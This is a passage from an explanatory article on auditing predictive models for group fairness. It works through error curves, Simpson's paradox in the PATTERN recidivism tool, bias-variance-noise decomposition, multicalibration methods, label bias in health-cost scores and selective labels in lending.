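The reviews also report how often people in each risk group reoffended. For men released in fiscal 2016, the 2021 review gives a predictive value of 66% for both Black and white men rated medium or high risk. That looks like equal treatment. The review's appendix has the counts for each band, from which the rates can be calculated:

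| Released in fiscal 2016 | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| Medium risk | 53% | 50% |
| High risk | 74% | 74% |
| Medium and high together | 66% | 66% |

Black men at medium risk reoffended about three percentage points less often than white men at medium risk, which is slightly more than chance would explain. The combined figures are equal because 69% of the Black men in the higher-risk group were in the high band, compared with 63% of the white men.

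By fiscal 2019 the predictive values had separated. Among men rated medium or high risk, 72% of white men and 66% of Black men reoffended. Part of that change may come from new cutoffs, which took effect between the two reviews and which the later review applied to the 2019 group. Here are all four bands, again calculated from the counts:

| Released in fiscal 2019 | White men | Black men | White minus Black |
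|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 11.8% | 6.7% | +5.1 |
| Low | 32.3% | 29.7% | +2.6 |
| Medium | 63.1% | 55.3% | +7.8 |
| High | 80.4% | 75.6% | +4.8 |
| Minimum and low together | 25.8% | 27.5% | −1.8 |
| Medium and high together | 71.6% | 65.6% | +6.0 |
| All men | 43.2% | 50.0% | −6.8 |

Black men reoffended less often than white men in every band, but more often in the combined lower-risk group. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because a third of the white men in that group were in the minimum band, compared with a tenth of the Black men. The same reversal occurs among men released in fiscal 2016 and 2017. Someone who looked only at the combined group would conclude that the tool slightly underpredicted Black men's risk, when it overpredicted their risk in both of the group's bands.

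Each of the four bands also averages over men with different risks. The low band covers 34 points, and the odds of reoffending rise by about 6% per point, so a man at the top of the band has roughly six times the odds of a man at the bottom. If the odds ratio of 0.71 held within the band, a white rate of 32.3% would imply a Black rate of about 25%. The actual Black rate was 29.7%, probably because Black men in the low band had higher scores than white men in it. The gap averaged over the bands, with equal weight on each group's composition, is 4.7 points. It is 6.6 points in the regression, which compares men with the same score.

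Native American men show the cost of a single cutoff most clearly. In the lower-risk group, 47% of them did not reoffend, compared with 74% of white men. Within the low band, 56% of Native American men did reoffend, about the same as the 55% of Black men in the medium band. On this tool, the first group qualifies for the extra credits and the second doesn't. (The violent tool takes the extra credits away from some of the Native American men, since it rates 73% of them as medium or high risk.)

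#### ProPublica's comparison, applied to PATTERN

The 2024 review also found that, among men who didn't reoffend, the general tool had rated 41% of Black men and 19% of white men as medium or high risk. That is close to the disparity ProPublica found in COMPAS, but PATTERN isn't calibrated between the groups, so the difference in error rates could come from the overprediction.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the disparity in false positive rates does not come from miscalibration. If Black men had stayed in the same score bands but reoffended as often as white men in each band, their false positive rate would have fallen from 41% to 37%, still almost twice the white rate. The remaining difference comes from how the two groups' scores are distributed. An auditor who saw only the error rates would therefore overestimate how much of the disparity better calibration could remove. If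 the tool were calibrated, its curves alone would not reveal the disparity.

The National Institute of Justice makes a similar distinction. It uses "differential impact" for differences in how groups are distributed across risk levels. It treats differential prediction as a form of racial bias and as its main concern about the tool. Melissa Hamilton, a law professor who has followed PATTERN closely, is less willing to separate the two. She told NPR, in a story published by Connecticut Public (2022), that a tool based on criminal history, prison discipline and education will almost inevitably produce disparities unless its developers correct for systemic biases in policing, prosecution, corrections and education.

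### Revisions to the tool

Outside consultants who checked PATTERN's original data found coding errors, and correcting them changed the weights of 37 of the 60 possible answers. Staff also filled in the assessments by hand, and in November 2020 more than 20% of prisoners had a different risk level on file from the one a computer calculated from their records. The Bureau of Prisons automated the scoring in August 2021. All the reviews' curves use computer-calculated scores, so they describe the formula, not the levels that staff assigned before then.

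Fixing the mistakes didn't remove the differential prediction. The consultants ran the same tests on the original version and got similar results. They also tried to narrow the gaps by repeatedly finding the item that contributed most to them and adjusting its points. This narrowed some gaps, but a change that reduced the error for one group could increase it for another, since the tool overpredicts for some groups and underpredicts for others.

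In April 2022 the attorney general raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on both general tools. On the women's tool, it rose from 35 points to 39. According to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), this made more people eligible for the extra credits and reduced nearly all the racial disparities in eligibility. The change could not affect differential prediction, because moving a cutoff doesn't change anyone's score. The overprediction for Black men at equal scores was larger in the next two reviews than in the 2021 review.

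Advisers and advocates have since recommended predicting convictions instead of arrests. The Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 to collect the necessary data. The 2024 review gives no completion date.

The next review was due to cover people released in fiscal 2020, the first group that included prisoners released after the Federal Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN in January 2020. Earlier groups left prison before anyone acted on their scores. The law requires a review every year, but a January 2026 archive copy of *AG Reports on FSA*, the Bureau's web page of official reports, listed no review of PATTERN after August 2024.

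## Finding the cause of a gap and choosing a repair

Error curves show where a model's errors differ between groups, but an auditor needs more evidence to find the cause, and the right repair depends on the cause. For example, PATTERN's reviewers suggested that missing tribal arrest records might explain why the tool underpredicted recidivism among Native Americans. If they are right, better records would help more than new point weights.

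### Four causes and their patterns

Suppose group B's errors are larger than group A's. These are the patterns that four common causes tend to leave:

| Cause | B's signed curve | B's squared curve | With more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's form doesn't suit B | Away from zero at some predictions | Higher at those predictions | Hardly changes |
| Too few examples of B | Often slopes upward | Higher | Gap shrinks |
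| B's outcomes vary more | Near zero | Higher | Gap remains |
| A useful predictor is missing | Away from zero if the predictor's average differs between groups | Usually higher | Gap remains |

The first pattern could arise if pay rises steadily with experience in A but levels off after 20 years in B. If A is much larger, a straight line fitted to everyone will mostly follow A and overpredict for experienced members of B. Their predictions are high, so B's signed curve rises at the right-hand end. Using a model that can fit curves would change this, but adding a million records wouldn't.

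The upward slope in the second row comes from overfitting. Suppose the best possible predictions for members of B have a standard deviation of $20,000, and a small training sample adds unrelated chance errors with a standard deviation of $10,000. The highest predictions then tend to be ones that the chance errors pushed up. If both the best possible predictions and the errors are normally distributed, the slope of the signed curve is 10²/(20² + 10²) = 0.2, so predictions $50,000 above B's mean are $10,000 too high on average. With ten times as many examples, the variance of the chance errors would typically fall to a tenth, and the overprediction at that point to about $1,200.

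For the last row, suppose the model has no data on hours worked, and members of B work fewer hours than members of A with the same recorded characteristics. The model overpredicts for B and underpredicts for A. If it is calibrated for everyone together, these errors cancel out at each predicted value. If hours instead vary between individuals but not on average between the groups, the signed curves stay at zero and the missing input only adds scatter. An auditor can't tell from the curves alone whether scatter comes from a missing input or from variation in income that nobody could predict.

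### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the difference between two groups' errors into three parts. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new sample of the same size. For a person with given inputs and a given group, let y* be the best possible prediction and f̄ the average prediction of all these models. The expected squared error is

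E[(Y − f)²] = E[(Y − y*)²] + (f̄ − y*)² + E[(f − f̄)²]

The first term is noise, the second is bias, and the third is variance. Averaging each term over a group's members gives the group's total, and subtracting one group's terms from the other's splits the gap. For example, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 100 | 1 | 2 | 103 |
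| Group B | 100 | 16 | 9 | 125 |
| Gap | 0 | 15 | 7 | 22 |

More examples of B could remove most of the 7, but only a better model could remove the 15.

A model can have bias, in the sense used here, even when its signed error is zero. Suppose half of B's members should have a prediction of $30,000 and half $70,000. A model that always predicts $50,000 for B has an average signed error of zero, but each prediction is off by $20,000, so its bias is 20² = 400, measured in thousands of dollars squared. On the squared error curve, this bias looks like scatter.

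Variance is the easiest part to estimate, because developers can retrain the model on resampled data and measure how much each person's prediction changes. To estimate noise, they can compare the outcomes of people with nearly identical inputs, but few people have a close match when the model uses many inputs. Chen and colleagues point out that no method is sure to converge on the right answer without assumptions about the data. Bias is the error left after subtracting variance and noise, so developers can't calculate it without knowing the noise. When two models predict for the same people, though, the noise is the same for both and cancels out, so developers can still compare the models' bias.

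A learning curve helps to separate the parts. The developers train on samples of increasing size n and fit each group's error with

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where δ is the floor that the error approaches. If B's squared error is 300 with 1,000 examples, 250 with 4,000 and 225 with 16,000, the part above the floor halves each time the sample quadruples, and the floor is 200. If A's floor is also 200, more data should close the gap. If A's floor is 150, a gap of 50 will remain, due to noise or to bias that more data can't remove.

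#### Income, mortality and book reviews

Chen and colleagues' income study trained a random forest on the Adult data without sex as an input. The forest wrongly predicted a low income for 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men. The gap in this error rate fell by 40% as the training sample grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gave a gap of about four percentage points. The forest also wrongly predicted a high income for 11% of low-earning men and 3% of low-earning women. More data wouldn't narrow that gap, which was still projected to be about eight points with unlimited data.

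The lowest achievable error rate, estimated with a nearest-neighbor method, was between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. Much of this difference probably comes from the $50,000 cutoff, which about 30% of the men but only 10% of the women exceeded.

In the mortality study, a model predicted hospital deaths from the clinical notes of 25,879 intensive care patients. Black and Hispanic patients died at similar rates, 10.9% and 10.3%, but the model's error rates for them differed widely. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients in the "other" ethnic group. The whole data set has only 832 Hispanic patients, so the 12% must be based on few cancer cases. Adding training data didn't reliably reduce the model's errors, so Chen and colleagues recommend collecting laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

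The third study, the only one of the three with a numerical outcome, predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, which received only 18% of the reviews. The fitted floors were almost identical, at 0.0011 and 0.0013, so Chen and colleagues conclude that sampling more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

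Those floors are hard to believe, because they imply that enough data would make ratings almost perfectly predictable from the text. Chen and colleagues warn that floors are difficult to estimate. Their second experiment is better evidence. They held the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and gradually added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. This result supports collecting more data, but it also suggests that the two groups differ in how hard they are to predict, and that equal numbers would reverse the gap.

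### An upper limit on the gap

Chi and colleagues relate the gap in mean squared error to differences between the groups' outcomes. Let M be a number that no outcome or prediction exceeds in size. Their limit is

gap ≤ 8M²d + 3Mr

Here d is the total variation distance between the groups' outcomes, which is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any event, such as earning over $50,000. The quantity r is the average difference between the groups' mean predictions for people with the same outcome.

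The limit is very loose. For example, incomes between zero and $200,000 can be rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so that M = 1. If the groups' incomes are roughly normally distributed with means of $55,000 and $45,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, d is about 0.2 and the first term is 1.6. A model that predicts $50,000 for everyone has r = 0 and a mean squared error of 0.0425 in both groups. The actual gap is therefore zero, and even the error within each group is far smaller than 1.6.

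The formula is more useful as a guide to training, because developers can reduce r even though they can't change d. Chi and colleagues do this by training the model against a second model, which is trained to identify a person's group from the outcome and the first model's internal representation of the inputs. On five benchmark data sets, this reduced the gap while largely preserving accuracy. They recommend it where collecting more data is too slow or expensive. But reducing r moves the model toward separation, which can create a signed error gap between people with equal predictions.

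A companion result gives the minimum error under statistical parity, where both groups have the same distribution of predictions. The two groups' mean squared errors must add up to at least half the squared distance between their outcome distributions. If that distance is $10,000, the sum is at least 50 (in thousands of dollars, squared), so at least one group has a root mean squared error of $5,000 or more.

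### An automatic diagnosis

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested whether an audit program could name the cause of a gap. They simulated 16 medical prediction tasks, with 12,000 patients each, three times under each of three conditions, for 144 cases. The first condition had no disparity beyond real differences in risk. In the second, some inputs were misleadingly high for a disadvantaged group, and the model relied on them. In the third, about 40% of uninsured patients had the wrong outcome on record.

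The program runs two checks. It replaces the suspect inputs with values typical of a better-off group and measures how much the predictions change. It also compares the group's average absolute error with everyone else's. It then subtracts the results of a matching simulation without the disparity and identifies either the model or the records as the cause, depending on which check shows the larger excess.

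This gave the right answer in all 144 cases. Roy and colleagues then built both faults into the same data. The program attributed the gap to the model in 21 of 48 runs and to the records in 27, so each answer identified at most one of the two faults. In another 48 runs only the model was at fault, but the program checked the wrong inputs. It never identified the model as the cause, finding no material disparity in 36 runs and attributing the gap to the records in 12. Nothing in its output distinguished those 36 false all-clears from correct ones.

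Roy and colleagues advise treating the answer as a ranking of possible explanations and justifying the choice of inputs before the audit. The perfect score is weak evidence of performance in real audits, because they have no matching data set without the disparity to subtract. The program also can't identify a shortage of training examples or a missing predictor as the cause.

### Matching the repair to the cause

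More examples from group B reduce variance, and better predictors reduce noise. If the model's form causes the gap, developers can choose a more flexible one or let an input such as experience have a different effect in each group. They can go further and fit a separate model for each group, but Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that this raised the error rates of both groups because each model had fewer examples to learn from.

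Sometimes a single model can't fit both groups well, as with the straight line that mostly follows A. Training with a limit on each group's loss can then shift the fit toward B. If B's larger error is all noise, the limit can't reduce it.

These repairs all involve retraining, whereas recalibration corrects the existing model's predictions. Recalibration can remove a gap in signed error whatever the cause, but it doesn't change the scatter in outcomes among people with the same prediction.

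#### Recalibrating one group

Suppose an auditor has new data on 2,000 members of B, 500 at each of four predictions, and actual incomes have a standard deviation of $15,000 at each. In thousands of dollars:

| Prediction | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | +1 | +3 | +6 | +10 |
| Corrected prediction | 19 | 37 | 54 | 70 |
| Squared error before | 226 | 234 | 261 | 325 |
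| Squared error after | 225 | 225 | 225 | 225 |

The correction subtracts the signed error curve from the prediction. This reduces B's root mean squared error from about $16,200 to $15,000, and the remaining error is scatter.

These figures leave out the uncertainty in the corrections, which is small with 500 people at each prediction. With only 25 people at each, every estimated error has a standard error of $3,000, which adds 9 to the squared error after correction. At a prediction of $20,000, the correction would remove 1 and add 9. At $40,000 it would add as much as it removed, and only the two highest predictions would improve.

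With so little data, it is safer to estimate fewer numbers, for example by fitting a straight line to B's outcomes. The equivalent for risk scores is Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept on the log-odds scale. Roy and colleagues applied it to each insurance group separately. Calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs, but the gap in error rates narrowed in only 19. They define this gap as the largest difference between groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. As in the COMPAS dispute, calibrated scores don't guarantee equal error rates. Adding a separate risk threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48 runs, from 0.51 to 0.22 on average.

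### Multicalibration

Recalibrating women and then Black people can upset the first correction, because the groups overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group on a list, including overlapping ones. Their method is a loop:

1. Divide the range of predictions into narrow levels.
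2. Find a group and level with enough people in it where the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than a set tolerance.
3. Shift the predictions of everyone in that group and level by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such group and level remain.

They developed it for probabilities, but the loop uses only averages, so it also works for incomes. In this example, everyone starts with a prediction of $50,000, the level runs from $43,000 to $53,000, and the tolerance is $500. The list contains two groups, women and Black people, and the four combinations are equally large. The table shows signed errors in thousands of dollars:

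| | Black women | Black men | White women | White men | Average squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Women average +4: subtract 4 | +4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| Black people average +2: subtract 2 | +2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Women average −1: add 1 | +3 | −2 | −3 | 0 | 5.5 |

Women now average zero and Black people average +0.5, so the loop stops.

Each correction lowers the mean squared error by the share of people it affects times the square of the shift. The first one lowers it by ½ × 4² = 8. The error can't fall below zero, so the loop must end. For a risk score, if every correction moves at least 1% of the population by at least 0.05, each one lowers the error by at least 0.000025, so there can be at most 40,000. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the loop therefore needn't reduce accuracy, though it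 makes the model more complex.

The loop can also make predictions worse for groups that aren't on the list, because the guarantee doesn't cover them. White women's predictions in the example were correct at the start and $3,000 too low at the end. If Black women were also on the list, the loop could meet all three requirements exactly only by getting all four combinations right. It would then have to move Black women's predictions to $42,000, which is in the next level down, and check the averages there too.

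To use the result, developers have to keep the corrections in order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes saving them as a list and applying them one at a time to each new prediction.

The loop also needs a lot of data. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026), recent work shows that the necessary sample grows roughly with the inverse cube of the permitted error, so halving that error takes about eight times as many people. The paper also proves that measuring a given model's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated model, which is a problem for auditors with long lists of groups.

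#### Multiaccuracy

Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement: each group's average error only has to be close to zero. A model can meet it while overpredicting a group's incomes by $5,000 at low predictions and underpredicting them by $5,000 at high ones. Multicalibration would require correcting both errors, but multiaccuracy needs less data. By Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' formula, halving the permitted error takes data on about four times as many people.

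Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, find the groups automatically. They train a second model, the auditor, to predict the first model's errors from people's characteristics. If the auditor succeeds, the algorithm uses its output to correct the predictions, then repeats the audit. The algorithm also audits people with original scores above and below one half separately, which can catch some errors that cancel out between low and high predictions.

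The auditor doesn't need to know anyone's race or sex if other inputs are related to those traits. Kim and colleagues tested the method on gender recognition in photographs, a partly simulated medical diagnosis task, and income prediction with the Adult data. Accuracy improved for minority groups in all three cases, and overall.

### When multicalibration beats ordinary training

Ordinary training may already make most of these corrections. If shifting one group's predictions would lower the squared error, a flexible model trained on enough data will usually have learned that shift. Liu and colleagues' result on group calibration, described earlier, is consistent with this.

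Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested multicalibration on nine data sets, with 10 to 20 groups in each. On three of the five tabular data sets, including census incomes, it reduced the worst group's calibration error by at most 0.01 for models that were already well calibrated, such as neural networks and random forests. On mortgage data the reduction was 0.03 to 0.07. For poorly calibrated models, such as naive Bayes, the reduction was 0.05 or more, but isotonic regression fitted to all groups together often did about as well. The reductions were larger for images and text. For one image model, the worst group's error fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

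The correction can also make a model worse. On a medical spending dataset, the original loop lowered a neural network's accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5% and raised the worst group's calibration error from 0.086 to 0.104. This is partly because the loop needs data the model hasn't trained on, which leaves less for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites these results as evidence that simple calibration can produce better multicalibration than setting data aside for a separate step.

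*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains from a method now in use at Meta. The method trains decision trees on people's characteristics and the model's current prediction, so the trees can find errors that occur in one group at one level of prediction. It then repeats this with the new predictions until performance on held-out data stops improving. On 11 public data sets, it reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average across a large collection of automatically generated groups. Isotonic regression reduced it by 10% and the original loop by 1%.

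For the few groups that an auditor might name in advance, the contest was closer:

| Method | Average reduction in multicalibration error, named groups |
|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% |
| Discretization-free multicalibration | 51% |
| Original loop | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% |

The second method also uses decision trees but requires a list of groups. Its paper, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), found that ordinary training sometimes left little to improve, though a correction usually reduced the error further.

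These results conflict less with those of Hansen and colleagues than they seem to. Tax and colleagues use Guy and colleagues' measure in units of expected noise, so the same miscalibration gives a higher value in a larger data set. They report that it fell by 93% on 3.2 million employment records, but by only 4% on 30,000 credit card customers and 3% on 11,079 medical records. Improving a group's calibration by 0.01 can greatly reduce this measure and still make little difference to anyone in the group.

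The starting model was also a logistic regression, which can't represent most interactions between inputs unless developers add them by hand. On the national income data, MCGrad added 35 rounds of trees. Some of the improvement may come from trees predicting better than logistic regression, and comparing MCGrad with trees trained directly on the outcome would settle this. The objection doesn't apply to the results from Meta's own systems, because the 27 models in one trial were already tree-based and had Platt scaling. MCGrad significantly outperformed 24 of them. But the trial measured overall performance, so it doesn't show whether errors became more equal between groups.

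Both studies cover only yes-or-no outcomes. For an income model, the easiest approach is to recalibrate it for everyone together, redraw each group's curve on new data, and try multicalibration only if clear gaps remain.

### Using group membership in a correction

Recalibration by group requires knowing each person's group at the time of prediction, and it can give different predictions to two people who differ only in group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that singling out groups by sensitive characteristics can be illegal in some contexts. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Roy and colleagues say that group-specific thresholds, which were very effective in their simulations, need explicit legal, ethical and clinical oversight for the same reason.

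Even where the law allows a correction, the people who run a model may not know which groups to correct for. Tax and colleagues report that teams often haven't settled on a list of groups, and that definitions change with law and policy. MCGrad needs only a list of characteristics, such as age and country, and finds the groups itself. If race is one of those characteristics, though, the system still needs data on each person's race.

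Chi and colleagues' method uses group membership only during training, and Kim and colleagues' auditor can work without group membership. But neither these methods nor Osei's random forest can distinguish between people whose recorded inputs are identical. If such people's outcomes differ by group, the developers' best hope is to find what accounts for the difference, such as hours worked, and add it to the model.

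## What the curves cannot show

Recalibration flattens a group's signed error curve by matching the predictions to the recorded outcomes. If those records measure the wrong thing, or cover only some of the people, the curve can be flat while the predictions are still wrong. Even accurate curves are not enough to determine whether a model is fair.

### The wrong outcome

US hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for high-risk care management, which gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing time and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one of them using a large hospital's data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

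The tool predicts a patient's medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims and doesn't use race. The results depend on which outcome the auditor compares with the score:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

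Black and White patients with the same score differ in cost by only 3% to 4%, so their signed error curves for cost would nearly coincide. But at the 97th percentile of scores, where the hospital enrolls patients automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. At any given score, they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

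This happens because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, such as transportation, job demands, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

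A little algebra shows why the cost curves miss this. Let Y be the recorded outcome and Y* the outcome that matters, in the same units. Then

E[f − Y* | f = v, G = g] = b_g(v) + E[Y − Y* | f = v, G = g]

The last term is the average error in the outcome label, which the signed curve b_g(v) leaves out. Let Y* be what a Black patient would cost if the health system spent as much on them as on an equally sick white patient. If actual cost averages $1,801 less than Y* at every score, the tool understates Black patients' needs by that amount even if the cost curve is perfectly flat.

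Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label. Here is what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

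Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the Black share of the top group. The study's best-known figure is a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, which comes from a simulation. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair was equally sick. A real tool probably couldn't achieve that increase, because the swaps use patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance. The swaps also never replace a healthier Black patient with a sicker white one.

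The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting an index of health and cost instead of cost alone reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The best way to address the label problem is to plot several outcomes against the same score. They don't need the same units as the prediction, because the auditor is comparing two groups at equal scores. But these outcomes may also be biased. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so even the count of chronic conditions could understate how sick Black patients are.

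#### Rearrest and reconviction

Recidivism tools have a similar problem, since police arrest only some of the people who reoffend. Suppose they arrest 60% of reoffenders in group A and 75% in group B, and never arrest anyone by mistake. If 30% of the people who score 0.30 in each group are rearrested, the signed curves for rearrest are zero at that score. But 50% of those people in A have reoffended, compared with 40% in B.

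The label can also make a visible gap look smaller than it is. PATTERN's general tool overpredicts rearrest for Black men relative to white men. If police are also more likely to arrest Black men who reoffend than white men who reoffend, the gap is even larger for actual offending.

In 2022, the National Institute of Justice was discussing with experts how to define recidivism. It later suggested that replacing rearrest with reconviction might reduce some of PATTERN's differential prediction. According to the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *FBOP Partners with UC Berkeley* (2023), data science professors and students would help the Bureau become the first part of the Justice Department to look beyond rearrest in its criminal history data.

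More than two years later, the project had no result to report. In January 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Federal Prisons*. The report says researchers were still assessing whether they could obtain reconviction data, and concludes that it is too soon to tell whether they can collect and use the data.

Recorded reconviction rates can also differ between groups because the records are incomplete. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2017) found that criminal records often lack the court's decision after an arrest. It counted these cases as if no reconviction had occurred, so its reconviction figures are too low. Suppose courts reconvict 18% of the people with a certain score in each of two groups, but the records include 90% of convictions in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates are then 16.2% and 10.8%, and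 the whole gap is due to missing records.

An auditor could draw separate curves for rearrest, reconviction and arrest for violence. A gap that appears in all of them is harder to attribute to one faulty label. But all three depend on whom the police arrest, so agreement between them doesn't rule out a bias in policing.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and a court never learns whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An error curve can include only people whose outcomes are known, and they may differ from others with the same prediction.

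Let r be the share of applicants approved at some score, p₁ their default rate, and p₀ the unknown rate at which the rejected applicants would have defaulted. The default rate for everyone with that score is

p = r p₁ + (1 − r)p₀

Since p₀ must lie between 0 and 1, p must lie between r p₁ and r p₁ + (1 − r). The width of this range is the share rejected. Take applicants with a predicted default risk of 0.20:

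| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share approved | 80% | 50% |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 20% | 20% |
| Possible default rate for all applicants | 16% to 36% | 10% to 60% |
| Same, if rejected applicants are between one and two times as risky as approved ones | 20% to 24% | 20% to 30% |

A plot of approved loans would show no error in either group. But if we make no assumptions, the score could overstate B's risk by up to 10 percentage points or understate it by up to 40. The assumption in the last row narrows the range to an understatement of at most 10 points for B and 4 for A.

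The most convenient assumption is that applicants in the same group with the same score are equally risky, whether they were approved or rejected. This is reasonable if loan officers rejected people for reasons unrelated to repayment, but doubtful if they saw something that isn't in the data, such as an unstable job. When the lender follows a strict cutoff, there are no repayment outcomes for applicants on the rejected side, so any curve drawn there is extrapolation.

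A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject and observe whether they repay, which is better than assuming their outcomes. If a group has 200 such loans and 20% default, the standard error of its default rate is about three percentage points.

Courts can't release defendants at random, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants with a certain score, and police rearrest nine of them. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 with the same score, and police rearrest 18. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would, the extra 30 defendants account for nine rearrests, a rate of 30%, but the rate for the ten whom neither judge releases is unknown.

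The curves also leave out cases that were excluded from the data. Studies of property assessments cover only homes that sold. The 2024 review of PATTERN left out 2,424 people, 5.7% of the sample, who lacked a current version of an earlier prison assessment. According to the National Institute of Justice, most of them had entered prison before September 2006. The curves therefore show little about prediction error for people who have served very long sentences.

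Decisions based on a prediction can also change the outcomes used to judge it. If a care management program keeps high-scoring patients out of the hospital, their predicted costs will look too high, even if the predictions were right about what would have happened without the program. Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the program didn't have a large effect on their health measures before comparing those measures with the scores.

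### Calibrated scores that discriminate

A lender with the right outcome for every applicant and scores calibrated within groups could still discriminate by ignoring information about individuals.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two neighborhoods, North and South. Applicants with strong credit histories default 5% of the time and those with weak histories 30% of the time, whatever their group or neighborhood. In North, 80% of each group have strong histories, so 10% of applicants default. In South, 40% of each group have strong histories, so 20% default. The lender ignores credit histories, predicts that each applicant's risk is their neighborhood's average, and rejects anyone whose predicted risk is above 15%.

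| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| North, strong history: approved | 640 | 160 |
| North, weak history: approved | 160 | 40 |
| South, strong history: rejected | 80 | 320 |
| South, weak history: rejected | 120 | 480 |
| Share of people with strong histories who are rejected | 11% | 67% |

In both groups, 10% of people with a score of 0.10 default, as do 20% of those with a score of 0.20. Both signed error curves are therefore at zero, but the lender rejects two thirds of the creditworthy applicants in group B and one ninth of those in group A.

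Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a lender wanting to avoid Black applicants could rely on neighborhood, deliberately ignore income and credit history, and still produce calibrated scores. They compare this to redlining, the practice by which US lenders refused loans in Black neighborhoods.

They recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying the same threshold to everyone. If the lender in the example did this using credit histories, it would approve all 1,200 people with strong histories and expect 60 defaults. It now makes 1,000 loans and expects 100 defaults. A lender that has the histories and doesn't use them is losing money, so an auditor should ask why.

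An auditor who has the credit histories can expose the problem by plotting a separate error curve for people with strong histories. The signed error for this group is +0.05 at a score of 0.10 and +0.15 at a score of 0.20. If nobody collected the histories, no error curve can show what the lender could have learned from them.

Even with individual scores, the lender would approve 72% of A and 48% of B. Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues argue that forcing approval rates to match can mean rejecting lower-risk people in one group while approving higher-risk people in the other. Someone who thinks past discrimination gave members of B weaker credit histories may still consider the difference unjust. The case for a single threshold assumes that the costs and benefits of a loan are the same for everyone at a given risk. That is questionable if one group has few other places to borrow.

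### Unequal curves without discrimination

A difference between curves does not prove discrimination, because it can also come from more variable incomes in one group or from an input that the developers had no way to measure.

Still, unequal accuracy can be a harm in itself, even if nobody intended it. In the earlier example, people with a predicted income of $50,000 earn that much on average in both groups, but the standard deviation of their incomes is $5,000 in A and $15,000 in B. Suppose their incomes are normally distributed and a lender offers them a repayment plan that they can afford only if they earn at least $42,000. About 5% of these borrowers in A and 30% in B could not afford the plan.

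Inaccurate predictions also make it harder for people to stand out. Suppose incomes in groups A and B have the same normal distribution, with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000. A model's predictions are also normally distributed and are calibrated within each group, but its R² is 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B. The standard deviation of the predictions is $20,000 times the square root of R², or about $15,500 in A and $8,900 in B.

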